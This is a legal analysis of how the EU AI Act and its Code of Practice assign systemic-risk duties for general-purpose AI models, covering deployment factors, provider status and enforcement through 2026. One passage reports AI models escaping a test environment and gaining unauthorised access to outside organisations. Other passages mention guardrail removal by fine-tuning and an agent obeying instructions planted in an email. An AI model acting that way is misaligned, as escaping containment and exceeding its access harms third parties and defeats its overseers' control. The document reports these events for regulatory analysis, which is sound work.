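# Deployment and distribution factors as systemic risk sources for providers of general-purpose AI models under EU rules

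## The EU rules for general-purpose AI models and who they bind

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence chiefly through the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products and services, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page sorts into four levels of risk. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build them into many different systems. Companies that put the most advanced of these models on the European market must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". Part of that risk depends on conditions outside the model, which people other than its maker often set. These conditions include the tools the model can reach, how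 many users it has, how its maker releases it and how easily someone can remove its safeguards.

Suppose a laboratory in California trains a large model, sells online access to it and publishes its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). A software company in Lyon builds the model into an assistant for IT departments, and a hospital in Turin buys the assistant. A stranger downloads the weights, fine-tunes a copy (trains it a little further on new examples) until it no longer refuses to write malicious software, and posts the result online. A criminal uses that copy to shut down the hospital's network, and patients miss their treatment. EU law binds nearly all of these parties, but it places them in different legal categories and gives them very unequal duties.

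### Models, systems and the parties around them

A model is the trained network alone. It becomes part of a system once someone adds the components that let people or other software use it, such as a chat window or a connection to the hospital's help desk. The company in Lyon built a system of this kind from the laboratory's model.

The laboratory is the model's provider. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. Being based in California makes no difference. The Lyon company is an integrator, which the Act calls a "downstream provider", because it builds someone else's model into its own AI system. It is responsible as the provider of that system. The hospital is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional activity. The stranger who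 fine-tuned the copy is a modifier, and on the Commission's reading becomes a provider only after a large change, generally one that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The attacker falls under criminal law. The patients can complain to an authority under the Act, but any claim for damages has to rest on liability law.

The laboratory's model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and change it. Free and open-source models are exempt from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes for the documentation duties.

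Supervision is also divided between models and systems. The Commission alone supervises model providers, through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, widened an exception by giving the AI Office exclusive competence over a system when the same company or corporate group also developed the underlying model, apart from certain products and public-sector uses. If the laboratory sold its own hospital assistant, the AI Office would normally oversee both the model and the assistant. Because the Lyon company provides the assistant instead, the AI Office oversees the model and a national authority oversees the assistant.

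### What systemic risk means, and which models are in the class

Article 3(65) of the Act sets three conditions for systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because they harm, or could foreseeably harm, people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society in general. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the provider through other companies to the end users of the products. Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the most advanced models improve.

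These conditions are in slight tension. If a small model from 2023 could have written the criminal's kind of software, the attack is poor evidence of systemic risk, however bad it was for the patients, because it did not depend on advanced capabilities. But the definition also includes reach and the value chain, neither of which a provider determines alone. A dangerous capability poses a different risk when it is available only through one company's login than when it is in ten thousand downloaded copies.

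A model can enter the regulated class by arithmetic. Article 51(2) presumes high-impact capabilities once the computation spent on training exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. For a standard language model, a common estimate of the total is six times the number of parameters (the weights) times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens comes to

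6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.02 × 10^25,

which is just over the line. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use a figure a hundred times lower, 10^23, as a sign that a model able to generate language, images or video from text counts as general-purpose at all.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. In the same notification, the provider may challenge the presumption by arguing that this model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The Commission may accept or reject the argument.

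The Commission can also designate a model that it judges equivalent in capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Distribution matters directly here because Annex XIII, which lists the criteria, presumes a high impact on the internal market once a provider has made a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The compute threshold does not take distribution into account, so two models with the same training compute fall under the same presumption even if one is available only through a narrow interface and the other is free for anyone to download. That difference is considered only when the provider assesses the risk.

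### The duties under Article 55

All providers of general-purpose models have duties under Article 53, mainly about documentation and copyright. Article 55 adds four for providers of models with systemic risk. They must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level;
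- track and document serious incidents, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures;
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyberattack.

The provider's responsibility for deployment risks rests mainly on Article 55(1)(b), which requires it to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including their sources, that "may stem from the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model. The provider must therefore consider, before and after release, what people who use the model or fine-tune copies of it could foreseeably do, even if it has never heard of them. This does not make it answerable for every harm. It would breach Article 55 by neglecting the risk of altered copies, but one criminal's misuse of a copy does not prove neglect.

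The 2026 amendments did not change Articles 51 to 55, which cover general-purpose AI models; the list of changes in Regulation 2026/1744 goes from Article 50 straight to Article 56(6). The amendments did delay the main requirements for high-risk AI systems. For the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, these requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. During the delay, an integrator whose product counts as high-risk has fewer enforceable duties than lawmakers first planned, so managing risk depends more on the model provider.

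### The Code of Practice and the guidelines

Article 55 is brief, and most of the practical detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's press release *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), and the Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the Safety and Security chapter (hereafter "the Code") concerns Article 55.

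The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that the Code's three chapters are an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than they would have by other routes. However, recital 41 of the amending regulation, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, describes the codes as having "limited legal effect" and granting no presumption of conformity. A provider that follows the Code therefore has a good argument that it complies, but the Commission can still find a breach. A provider that does not follow the Code must show by other adequate means that it meets the same duties.

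The same regulation removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act. Such approval could have given the Code general validity across the Union. The Commission must instead assess whether a code covers Articles 53 and 55 and publish its assessment.

The Commission's guidelines set out how it interprets the Act, for example on who counts as a provider, and the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on that interpretation. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

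The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) gave a slightly higher number for the first day. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show compliance on transparency and copyright in another way. Meta declined to sign, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers of widely used open-weight models, are not on the list either. Their absence matters particularly for deployment because all three have released models for anyone to download, and the Code's detailed measures on release and safeguards do not commit them. Article 55 still binds them if their models are in the systemic-risk class and on the EU market.

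### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), and order a provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93). It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Article 101). The staff is small for the task. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers began.

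The AI Office began with the mildest of these powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 under the title "Simple request for information". The Spanish site TIC's en la Web reported in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that the letters went to more than thirty companies that develop models or place them on the market, not to small firms that build on them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, so the Lyon company can now report the laboratory if it withholds what it is required to provide.

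Security incidents that summer made the requests more urgent. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during security tests, and Google disclosed a similar case in September (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai).

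On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to publicly mention a recall in connection with specific incidents. A recall would be effective for a model that runs on its provider's own servers, but it could not retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

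In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, as saying that the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Monitoring use goes beyond what happened in the laboratories. By late November the Commission had also asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also summarises an open letter from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories object that the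 most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check.

The Commission has not opened a formal case. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it was preparing investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

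It is disputed whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. Faisal (2026), in the secondary report *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, writes that Commission officials think the exclusion no longer applies once an escaped agent has effects outside the laboratory. Legal experts have questioned so broad a reading. The answer may differ by model. The case for exclusion looks strongest for the unreleased internal model that Faisal lists among the three Claude models involved. It looks much weaker for a model that was already on the market when the test went wrong, because the provider already had a duty under Article 55(1)(b) to assess risks from both development and use.

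## The deployment factors in the Code and their place in the risk decision

Article 55 obliges a provider to assess risks that stem from the use of its model, but it does not specify which facts about that use matter. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) fills this gap with a list of possible sources of systemic risk in Appendix 1.3 of its Safety and Security chapter. Fourteen are capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and ten are propensities, or tendencies, such as making things up. The remaining thirteen, in Appendix 1.3.3, are the deployment factors, which the Code calls "model affordances and other systemic risk sources". An affordance is something that a model's configuration or surroundings let it do, such as calling a tool or running many copies.

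### The thirteen entries

The Code does not assign control over the factors, so the last column below lists who can usually change each one in practice, in a case like that of the California laboratory, the Lyon integrator and the Turin hospital.

| Entry in Appendix 1.3.3 | What it means | Example | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Access to tools, computing power or physical systems | What the model can act through or draw on, including other AI models | The Lyon assistant can run commands on the hospital's servers | Integrator; provider in its own products |
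| 2. Scalability | How fast, and in how many copies, the model can work | A thousand copies search for software flaws at once | Provider on its own servers; for downloaded copies, whoever has the hardware |
| 3. Release and distribution strategies | How other people get the model | The laboratory publishes the weights as well as selling access | Provider, until the weights are public |
| 4. Level of human oversight | How much the model does without a person checking | The assistant resets passwords without asking anyone | Integrator and deployer |
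| 5. Vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails | How easily someone can strip out the safeguards | A stranger fine-tunes a copy until it stops refusing | Provider before release; nobody once copies are out |
| 6. Vulnerability to exfiltration | How easily the weights could leak or a thief could take them | An employee copies the weights to a private drive | Provider |
| 7. Lack of infrastructure security | Weak protection of the computers that store or run the model | A server holding the weights accepts a password alone | Provider and its cloud host |
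| 8. Number of business users and end-users | How many use the model, including through systems built on it | Hospital staff count when they use the assistant | Nobody fully; provider can cap its own service |
| 9. Offence-defence balance | Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and how many capable attackers there are | Criminals exploit flaws faster than hospitals install fixes | Nobody |
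| 10. Vulnerability of the affected environment | How fragile the surroundings are | The hospital runs outdated software | Deployer for its own network; otherwise nobody |
| 11. Lack of explainability or transparency | How hard it is to find out why the model did something | Engineers cannot trace why the assistant deleted an account | Provider, within the limits of the science |
| 12. Interactions with other AI models or systems | What happens when AI systems act on one another's output | The assistant obeys an instruction in an email from another company's agent | Nobody fully; integrators in part |
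| 13. Inappropriate use | Use for tasks that do not suit the model | The hospital uses the IT assistant to prioritise patients | Deployer and end users |

The provider has the main control over about six of these entries (2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 11), and it loses much of that control once the weights are public.

The list includes both properties of the model and conditions outside it. A laboratory can test how easily a model's safeguards can be removed before release. The balance between attack and defence, however, shifts when a software company fixes a flaw or a criminal group hires better programmers, so a model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights. A provider can only estimate this balance from outside evidence such as incident databases, market analyses and expert interviews.

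Some deployment factors also have a counterpart among the capabilities. Access to tools, a deployment factor, corresponds to skill at using them, a capability. A model capable of breaking into a network but not connected to one can only write instructions for a person to follow. Similarly, the amount of human oversight, which somebody chooses when setting up the system, corresponds to the model's ability to work autonomously.

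### Where the list comes from

Most of the entries come from the Act. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page states that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. It also lists "access to tools", "release and distribution strategies" and "the potential to remove guardrails" as influences, and these became entries 1, 3 and 5 almost word for word. The recital's "level of autonomy" corresponds to entry 4, model security to entries 6 and 7, and reach to entry 8. The Code divides the recital's conditions of misuse and effects of interaction among entries 9, 12 and 13. The entries on the fragility of the environment and the lack of explainability have no obvious equivalent in the recital, except for the "other factors" that end its list.

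A recital creates no duty by itself. The duty to assess these sources comes from Article 55(1)(b).

Several of the same factors also matter earlier, when the Commission decides whether to designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page lists the number of business and end users, autonomy, scalability and tools among the criteria. In an answer about AI agents (systems that take actions as well as produce text), the Commission writes that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in such a designation. The same answer cites entries 1, 4 and 12 as part of the risk management that follows. A connection to tools can therefore contribute both to a model's designation and to the later assessment of its risks.

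### What listing a factor does

Appendix 1.3 lists "non-exhaustive, potential systemic risk sources" for use in identifying risks. In the glossary, Samwald and colleagues define a systemic risk source as a factor that "alone or in combination with other factors might give rise to systemic risk". A model can have tools, public weights or millions of users without its provider breaching the Code. The provider breaches it by leaving these facts out of its analysis, or by going ahead after finding that they make the risk unacceptable.

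The thirteen entries in the list follow the word "including", which the glossary defines, along with its grammatical variations, as introducing the minimum required set. A provider may therefore have to add a factor that the drafters did not mention, such as a memory that lets the model carry plans from one session to the next. It must consider every entry, but it can conclude that one makes no difference to a particular risk. For example, vulnerability to theft adds little for a model whose weights are already public, and the Code's security commitment no longer applies once they are. Where the wording leaves doubt, signatories agree to interpret Appendix 1 in good faith, with the probability and severity of harm in mind.

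### How one factor reaches the release decision

Suppose the laboratory is assessing a new model's access to tools before release. It knows that integrators like the Lyon company want assistants that can run commands on their customers' servers.

Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, a provider must always identify four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must therefore include cyber offence whether or not the model has tools. For other risks, such as large-scale discrimination, the provider compiles candidates, analyses their nature and sources, and then decides which are systemic. A deployment factor can determine whether one of these other risks enters the process at all.

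**Scenarios (Measure 2.2).** The laboratory describes how the risk could turn into harm. In one scenario, a criminal steals an IT worker's login to the Lyon assistant and uses it to shut down the hospital's network. In another, the criminal has only a chat window and must carry out every command by hand. The Code lets the provider choose an appropriate number of scenarios and level of detail. Its recital (b) limits the inquiry to what is "reasonably foreseeable" about the surrounding system, other software and computing resources, which easily covers an IT assistant with access to servers.

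**Modelling and estimation (Measures 3.3 and 3.4).** The laboratory breaks each scenario into steps and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in words or in numbers. Take some invented figures. An attack has three steps: getting in, moving through the network and disabling the backups. With only a chat window, the chances of success at each step, given success at the earlier ones, are 50%, 20% and 10%. With tools they are 50%, 40% and 30%. The chance that a whole attack succeeds is then

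0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01 without tools, and 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06 with them.

If there are 100 serious attempts a year, and attackers have tools in 20% of them, the expected number of successful attacks is

100 × (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.06) = 2 a year.

At €5 million of damage each, the expected damage is €10 million. If the share with tools is really 50%, the expected number rises to 3.5 and the damage to €17.5 million. The model is the same in both cases, and the difference comes from integrators' decisions, which the laboratory can influence but has to guess in advance.

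Under Measure 4.1, a signatory must decide whether the risk is acceptable. Deployment factors have a less direct role in this step. For each of the four specified risks, the signatory must define measurable "systemic risk tiers" in terms of the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. A cyber offence tier, for example, might be the ability to take over a hospital-sized network without expert help. Because the tiers depend on capabilities, a model behind a login and an equally capable model that anyone can download may fall into the same tier.

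The difference between them has to enter the risk decision in other ways. Tiers may also incorporate risk estimates, such as the one above, but the Code does not require this. The provider must explain how it uses the tiers to decide, and why this keeps each risk and the overall risk acceptable. Tool access also affects how capabilities are measured, because testers must give the model tools like those it is expected to have in use. Outside the four specified risks, a provider may use other criteria if capability tiers are unsuitable. For a risk that depends mainly on audience size, it could base a criterion on the number of users.

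The decision must also include a safety margin that allows for limits, changes and uncertainties in the risk sources, the assessment and the effectiveness of safeguards. For risk sources, the Code's only example is an improvement in capabilities after the assessment. But deployment factors are risk sources by definition, so the margin must cover changes in them too. In the invented case, a laboratory that assumed a 20% share with tools should be able to show that the risk would remain acceptable at 50%, unless it has good reason to rule out that share.

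How much protection this gives depends on the provider's own standards. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers choose the level of risk they consider acceptable. It sees the timing as the safeguard, since a provider that has fixed its tiers in advance cannot loosen them just before a release. This works well for capabilities, which a provider can define and test ahead of time, but less well for deployment, because a provider can keep strictly to its tiers and still have guessed wrongly about what integrators will connect to the model.

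**Mitigation (Measures 4.2 and 5.1).** If the risk is not acceptable, the laboratory may not proceed. It must mitigate the risk, then repeat the identification, analysis and decision. Many mitigations change a deployment factor rather than the weights. The laboratory could restrict access to vetted customers, change its licence or usage rules, delay releasing the weights, or filter the model's inputs and outputs. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are robust enough against attempts to defeat them, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". A filter on the laboratory's own servers may be adequate for a model that runs only there, but it has no effect on a copy on someone else's computer. Testing is needed to determine how long built-in safeguards last in such copies.

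**The Model Report (Measures 7.1 to 7.3).** Finally, the laboratory writes its Model Report for the AI Office. It must describe the model's affordances, its past and expected use, and the versions on offer. It must also justify its decision, including the safety margin, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Measure 7.3 also requires it to state its assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model and build it into their own systems. The 20% assumption belongs here, as does a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk once testers have drawn out everything the model can do.

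These written assumptions may be the most useful part of the report for deployment risks, because the AI Office can later compare them with what happened. If half of the attempts turn out to involve tools, a condition in the laboratory's own report has failed. Measure 7.6 then calls for an update within a reasonable time after the laboratory becomes aware of the failure. If the laboratory itself adds a tool that materially changes what the model can do, it must finish the new assessment before offering the change on the market.

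### Which versions and whose use

The scope of all these steps depends on two broad definitions in the Code's glossary. A "model" can have many versions, including versions "fine-tuned for different purposes", with access to different tools, or with different safeguards. For risk assessment, Samwald and colleagues generally count all versions that together make up the systemic risk, including the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. A provider therefore cannot assess only a cautious chatbot and ignore a version of the same model that runs commands. But when a signatory compares one model with another, for example to argue that a new model is no riskier than an old one, "model" means a single version.

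"Use" means use "by the Signatory or other actors". This covers the Lyon company, the hospital and the criminal, as well as the laboratory's own staff, who may run the model with more tools and fewer restrictions than any customer.

Read literally, the two definitions together seem to make the stranger's altered copy a version of the laboratory's model, because the glossary does not specify who must do the fine-tuning or connect the tools. Measure 7.1 requires a description of the versions that are on the market "and/or used", but no provider could describe every copy on every private computer. Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed with the use of a model only if the risk is acceptable, but a provider cannot stop people from using weights they have already downloaded.

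Other parts of the text support a narrower reading. References to a model mean the relevant versions "as the context requires", recital (b) is limited to what is reasonably foreseeable, and Measure 10.1 requires documentation of integrations only as far as the signatory is aware of them. The most workable reading is that the provider must assess foreseeable kinds of altered copies and connected tools, without keeping an inventory of each one. On this reading, a provider must consider what could happen if someone removes the safeguards from its weights, without having to identify who does so.

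### Whether wide reach alone can create systemic risk

Entry 8 raises the harder interpretive question of whether a model with wide reach but without high-impact capabilities can pose systemic risk. A chatbot well behind the most advanced models might have 50 million users in the EU and lean slightly in one direction on political questions. No single conversation would do much harm, but together they might affect an election. Recital 110 describes systemic risk as increasing with reach, while the Act's definition ties that risk to high-impact capabilities, which this chatbot would lack.

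Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, argue for counting reach when assessing systemic risk. They wrote as outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and their study does not represent the Commission's position. They argue that any reasonably capable language model can have political, social and cultural biases, but that these endanger society only when the model is widely used. They accept that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But they regard harms from reach as almost certainly happening already, whereas experts disagree about how likely the dangers from advanced capabilities are.

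Their legal argument rests mainly on recital 111, under which a model should count as presenting systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". The "or" suggests that reach alone is enough. Article 51(1)(b) fits this reading because it allows the European Commission to designate a model with "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII also fits because it includes a presumption based on the number of business users. The Commission has named the number of users, scalability and access to tools as possible grounds for designating a model of equivalent impact.

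The opposing argument starts from the definition of systemic risk on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. In that definition, reach is only one way to meet the condition of a significant impact on the Union market, so it cannot replace the requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Appendix 1.2 of the Code likewise makes the link to those capabilities an essential characteristic of systemic risk and dependence on reach only a contributing one. Even recital 111 introduces its "or" with the premise that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", and a recital cannot override an article.

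In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the Code call the link to the most advanced capabilities the core of the definition of systemic risk. They drafted the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. The *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) from the European Commission, which enforces the Act, likewise describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models.

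Much then depends on what "specific" means. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, consider three interpretations. On the first, a whole category of risk must be unique to the most advanced models. Almost nothing would qualify, because older models can also help with disinformation and cyberattacks. On the second, it is enough that advanced models have the relevant ability, even if weaker ones share it. Text generation would then count, and the chatbot's bias could be systemic. They would welcome this more open definition but conclude that the Act does not support it. On the third, which they think prevails, the level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in weaker ones. This fits the Act's definition of risk as a combination of probability and severity, and recital 110's description of risk as increasing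 with capabilities.

For the chatbot, this means comparing it with an advanced model that has the same bias and audience. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chatbot's slanted answers change the political views of 50,000 of its 50 million users. If the advanced model would change the views of 55,000, the harm may be serious, but it is hardly specific to advanced capabilities. If the advanced model is much more persuasive and would change the views of 250,000, the extra risk could be systemic, in large part because of the size of the audience. On this view, reach multiplies a risk that capabilities create, so a provider of an advanced model has to count its users even though user numbers alone would not make the risk systemic.

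This is the stronger reading for deciding which risks to assess under Article 55. But the words "or an impact equivalent" give the Commission a real basis for relying on reach when it decides which models belong in the regulated class. These two conclusions are hard to reconcile, because the Commission could designate the chatbot for its audience and the provider could then argue that the bias is not a systemic risk and needs no assessment. Röttger and colleagues found that most obligations in the third draft of the Code were general enough to cover risks from reach, so a provider that wanted to assess the bias could do so within the same procedure. Hacker and colleagues would instead amend the Act to separate the definition of systemic risk from the choice of which models to regulate.

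They prefer the approach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which applies its systemic-risk duties to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, however advanced their technology. The AI Act instead ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, which creates what they call a "moving target problem". An older model can lose its classification when newer ones overtake it, even if it has the same faults and just as many users.

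## Deciding who is the provider after a model is integrated or modified

The duties described so far fall on the model's provider, so a company that builds on someone else's model, or alters it, needs to know whether it has become one. The Act's definition leaves the harder cases open. The European Commission deals with them in paragraphs 48 to 71 of its guidelines, which work as four questions in order:

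1. Who developed the model, or had it developed? That company or person is the candidate.
2. Where did the candidate first supply it? If that was in the EU, the candidate is the provider.
3. If the candidate supplied it only outside the EU, and another company brought it in as part of a system, had the candidate clearly excluded the EU market? If not, the candidate is still the provider. If so, the company that brought it in is the provider.
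4. Has anyone else modified the model, and with how much compute? Above a third of the original training compute, the modifier generally becomes the provider of the modified model.

### Developing a model and placing it on the market

The developer is usually easy to identify. If a company pays a contractor to train a model and then markets it, the company is the provider, not the contractor. If a laboratory uploads its model to a repository that another company hosts, the laboratory is still the provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, although the Commission would look at each case.

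Placing on the market means first supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. This includes selling access through an API (which lets customers' software send requests to the model), offering the model in a chatbot or phone app, installing it on a customer's own machines, or uploading it to a public repository for download. The California laboratory does two of these things, either of which would be enough. The stranger who posts a fine-tuned copy as a hobby may not be placing it on the market, however many people download it, because the activity may not be commercial.

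The Commission counts a model as being on the market, even if no customer can use it, when a company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A laboratory that lets an unreleased model sort job applications for its Dublin office would probably be covered, but one that only runs experiments on the model would not.

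The Commission's reading is that an unreleased model may already be on the market because of how its developer uses it internally. This goes further than the definition, since a laboratory that keeps a model to itself does not supply it to anyone, and a court might reject the reading. But it could matter for the security incidents of summer 2026, because the Act's research exclusion ends when a model goes on the market.

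A provider from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing its model on the market. Mätzler reports that the AI Office's requests of August 2026 show that it expects providers to have appointed a representative and checked whether their models meet the criteria.

### When the developer has stayed out of the EU

Suppose the California laboratory sells access only in the United States, and a company in Boston builds the model into an app that it sells to the hospital in Turin. Although the laboratory itself has supplied nothing in the EU, the Commission considers the model to be on the EU market once the app is, and considers the laboratory to be the model's provider.

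The laboratory can avoid this by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover systems that other companies intend to sell there. If the Boston company then sells the app in Turin anyway, it becomes the provider of both the model and the app. It would have to provide documentation about a training run it had no part in and, if the model has systemic risk, carry out evaluations and a risk assessment under Article 55.

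The Commission does not specify what wording is clear enough. For a model behind a login, a term in each customer's contract, backed by a block on European accounts, would probably be enough. A licence term is less convincing if people in the EU can still download the model, because making a model available for download there is itself a way of placing it on the market.

### What an integrator owes for its system

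The Lyon company receives the model inside the EU, so the laboratory remains the provider of the model and the Lyon company is the provider of the assistant. Hacker and Holweg stress this difference in *The regulation of fine-tuning* because Articles 53 to 55 apply only to model providers.

If the assistant is not high-risk, the Lyon company's duties are light. It must take steps to help its staff understand AI, and it must design the assistant so that people know they are dealing with an AI. Under the Commission's July 2026 transparency guidelines, an AI agent must also disclose the person it is acting for, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

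The laboratory has to give the Lyon company documentation. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what this documentation covers: the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policies, the tools and infrastructure needed for integration, and information about the training data.

A provider has considerably more duties if its system is high-risk, for example because it is meant to rank job applicants or prioritise emergency patients. The provider then needs technical documentation, a conformity assessment and continuing risk management. Under Article 25(1), another party takes over as provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

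An organisation can change a system's purpose almost by accident. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a personnel department that uses ChatGPT to do an initial screening of a few candidates. In their view, the employer immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if a person checks the result. The Turin hospital would be in the same position if it used its IT assistant to prioritise emergency patients. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, advises companies to work out in advance which changes would trigger new obligations.

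The Lyon company can affect who counts as the provider by how it describes its product. Mayer Brown reports that, under the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, a system's intended purpose would include high-risk uses if its provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not exclude those uses. An assistant advertised for "any hospital task" could therefore be high-risk from the start, with the Lyon company as its provider. If the instructions restrict the assistant to IT support but the hospital uses it for patients, the hospital becomes the provider.

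In that second case the Lyon company stops being the provider of that particular system, but it may still have to help the hospital. The European Union's 2026 amendment to Article 25(2) lists what this help includes:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

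The Lyon company is free of this duty if it clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one.

Article 25(4) also involves the laboratory. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI model for that system to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. It is unclear how a supplier could reach a written agreement with someone who downloads its model anonymously. The question is not yet urgent, because the EU has postponed Article 25 along with other high-risk rules.

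Hacker and Holweg would apply the rule on names to general-purpose models by analogy. In their view, a company that offered its staff a version of GPT-4 as "PromptCompany-GPT" would become the model's provider, but one that called it "UnicornGPT" would not, because that name does not suggest that the company helped develop the model. The Commission gives no such example. Since a model's provider must have developed the model or had it developed, a new name alone is probably not enough to make a company the provider.

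### The one-third rule

The Commission uses a different test for changes to the model itself. A modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the compute used for the modification as an indicator of such a change, with a threshold of one third of the original model's training compute.

The rule applies only to those other than the laboratory that developed the model. The Commission treats anything the laboratory does to its own model after the main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the laboratory does not create a new model but must keep its risk assessment up to date. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the draft guidelines had the same threshold, and that the final version made explicit that the rule excludes the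 original laboratory.

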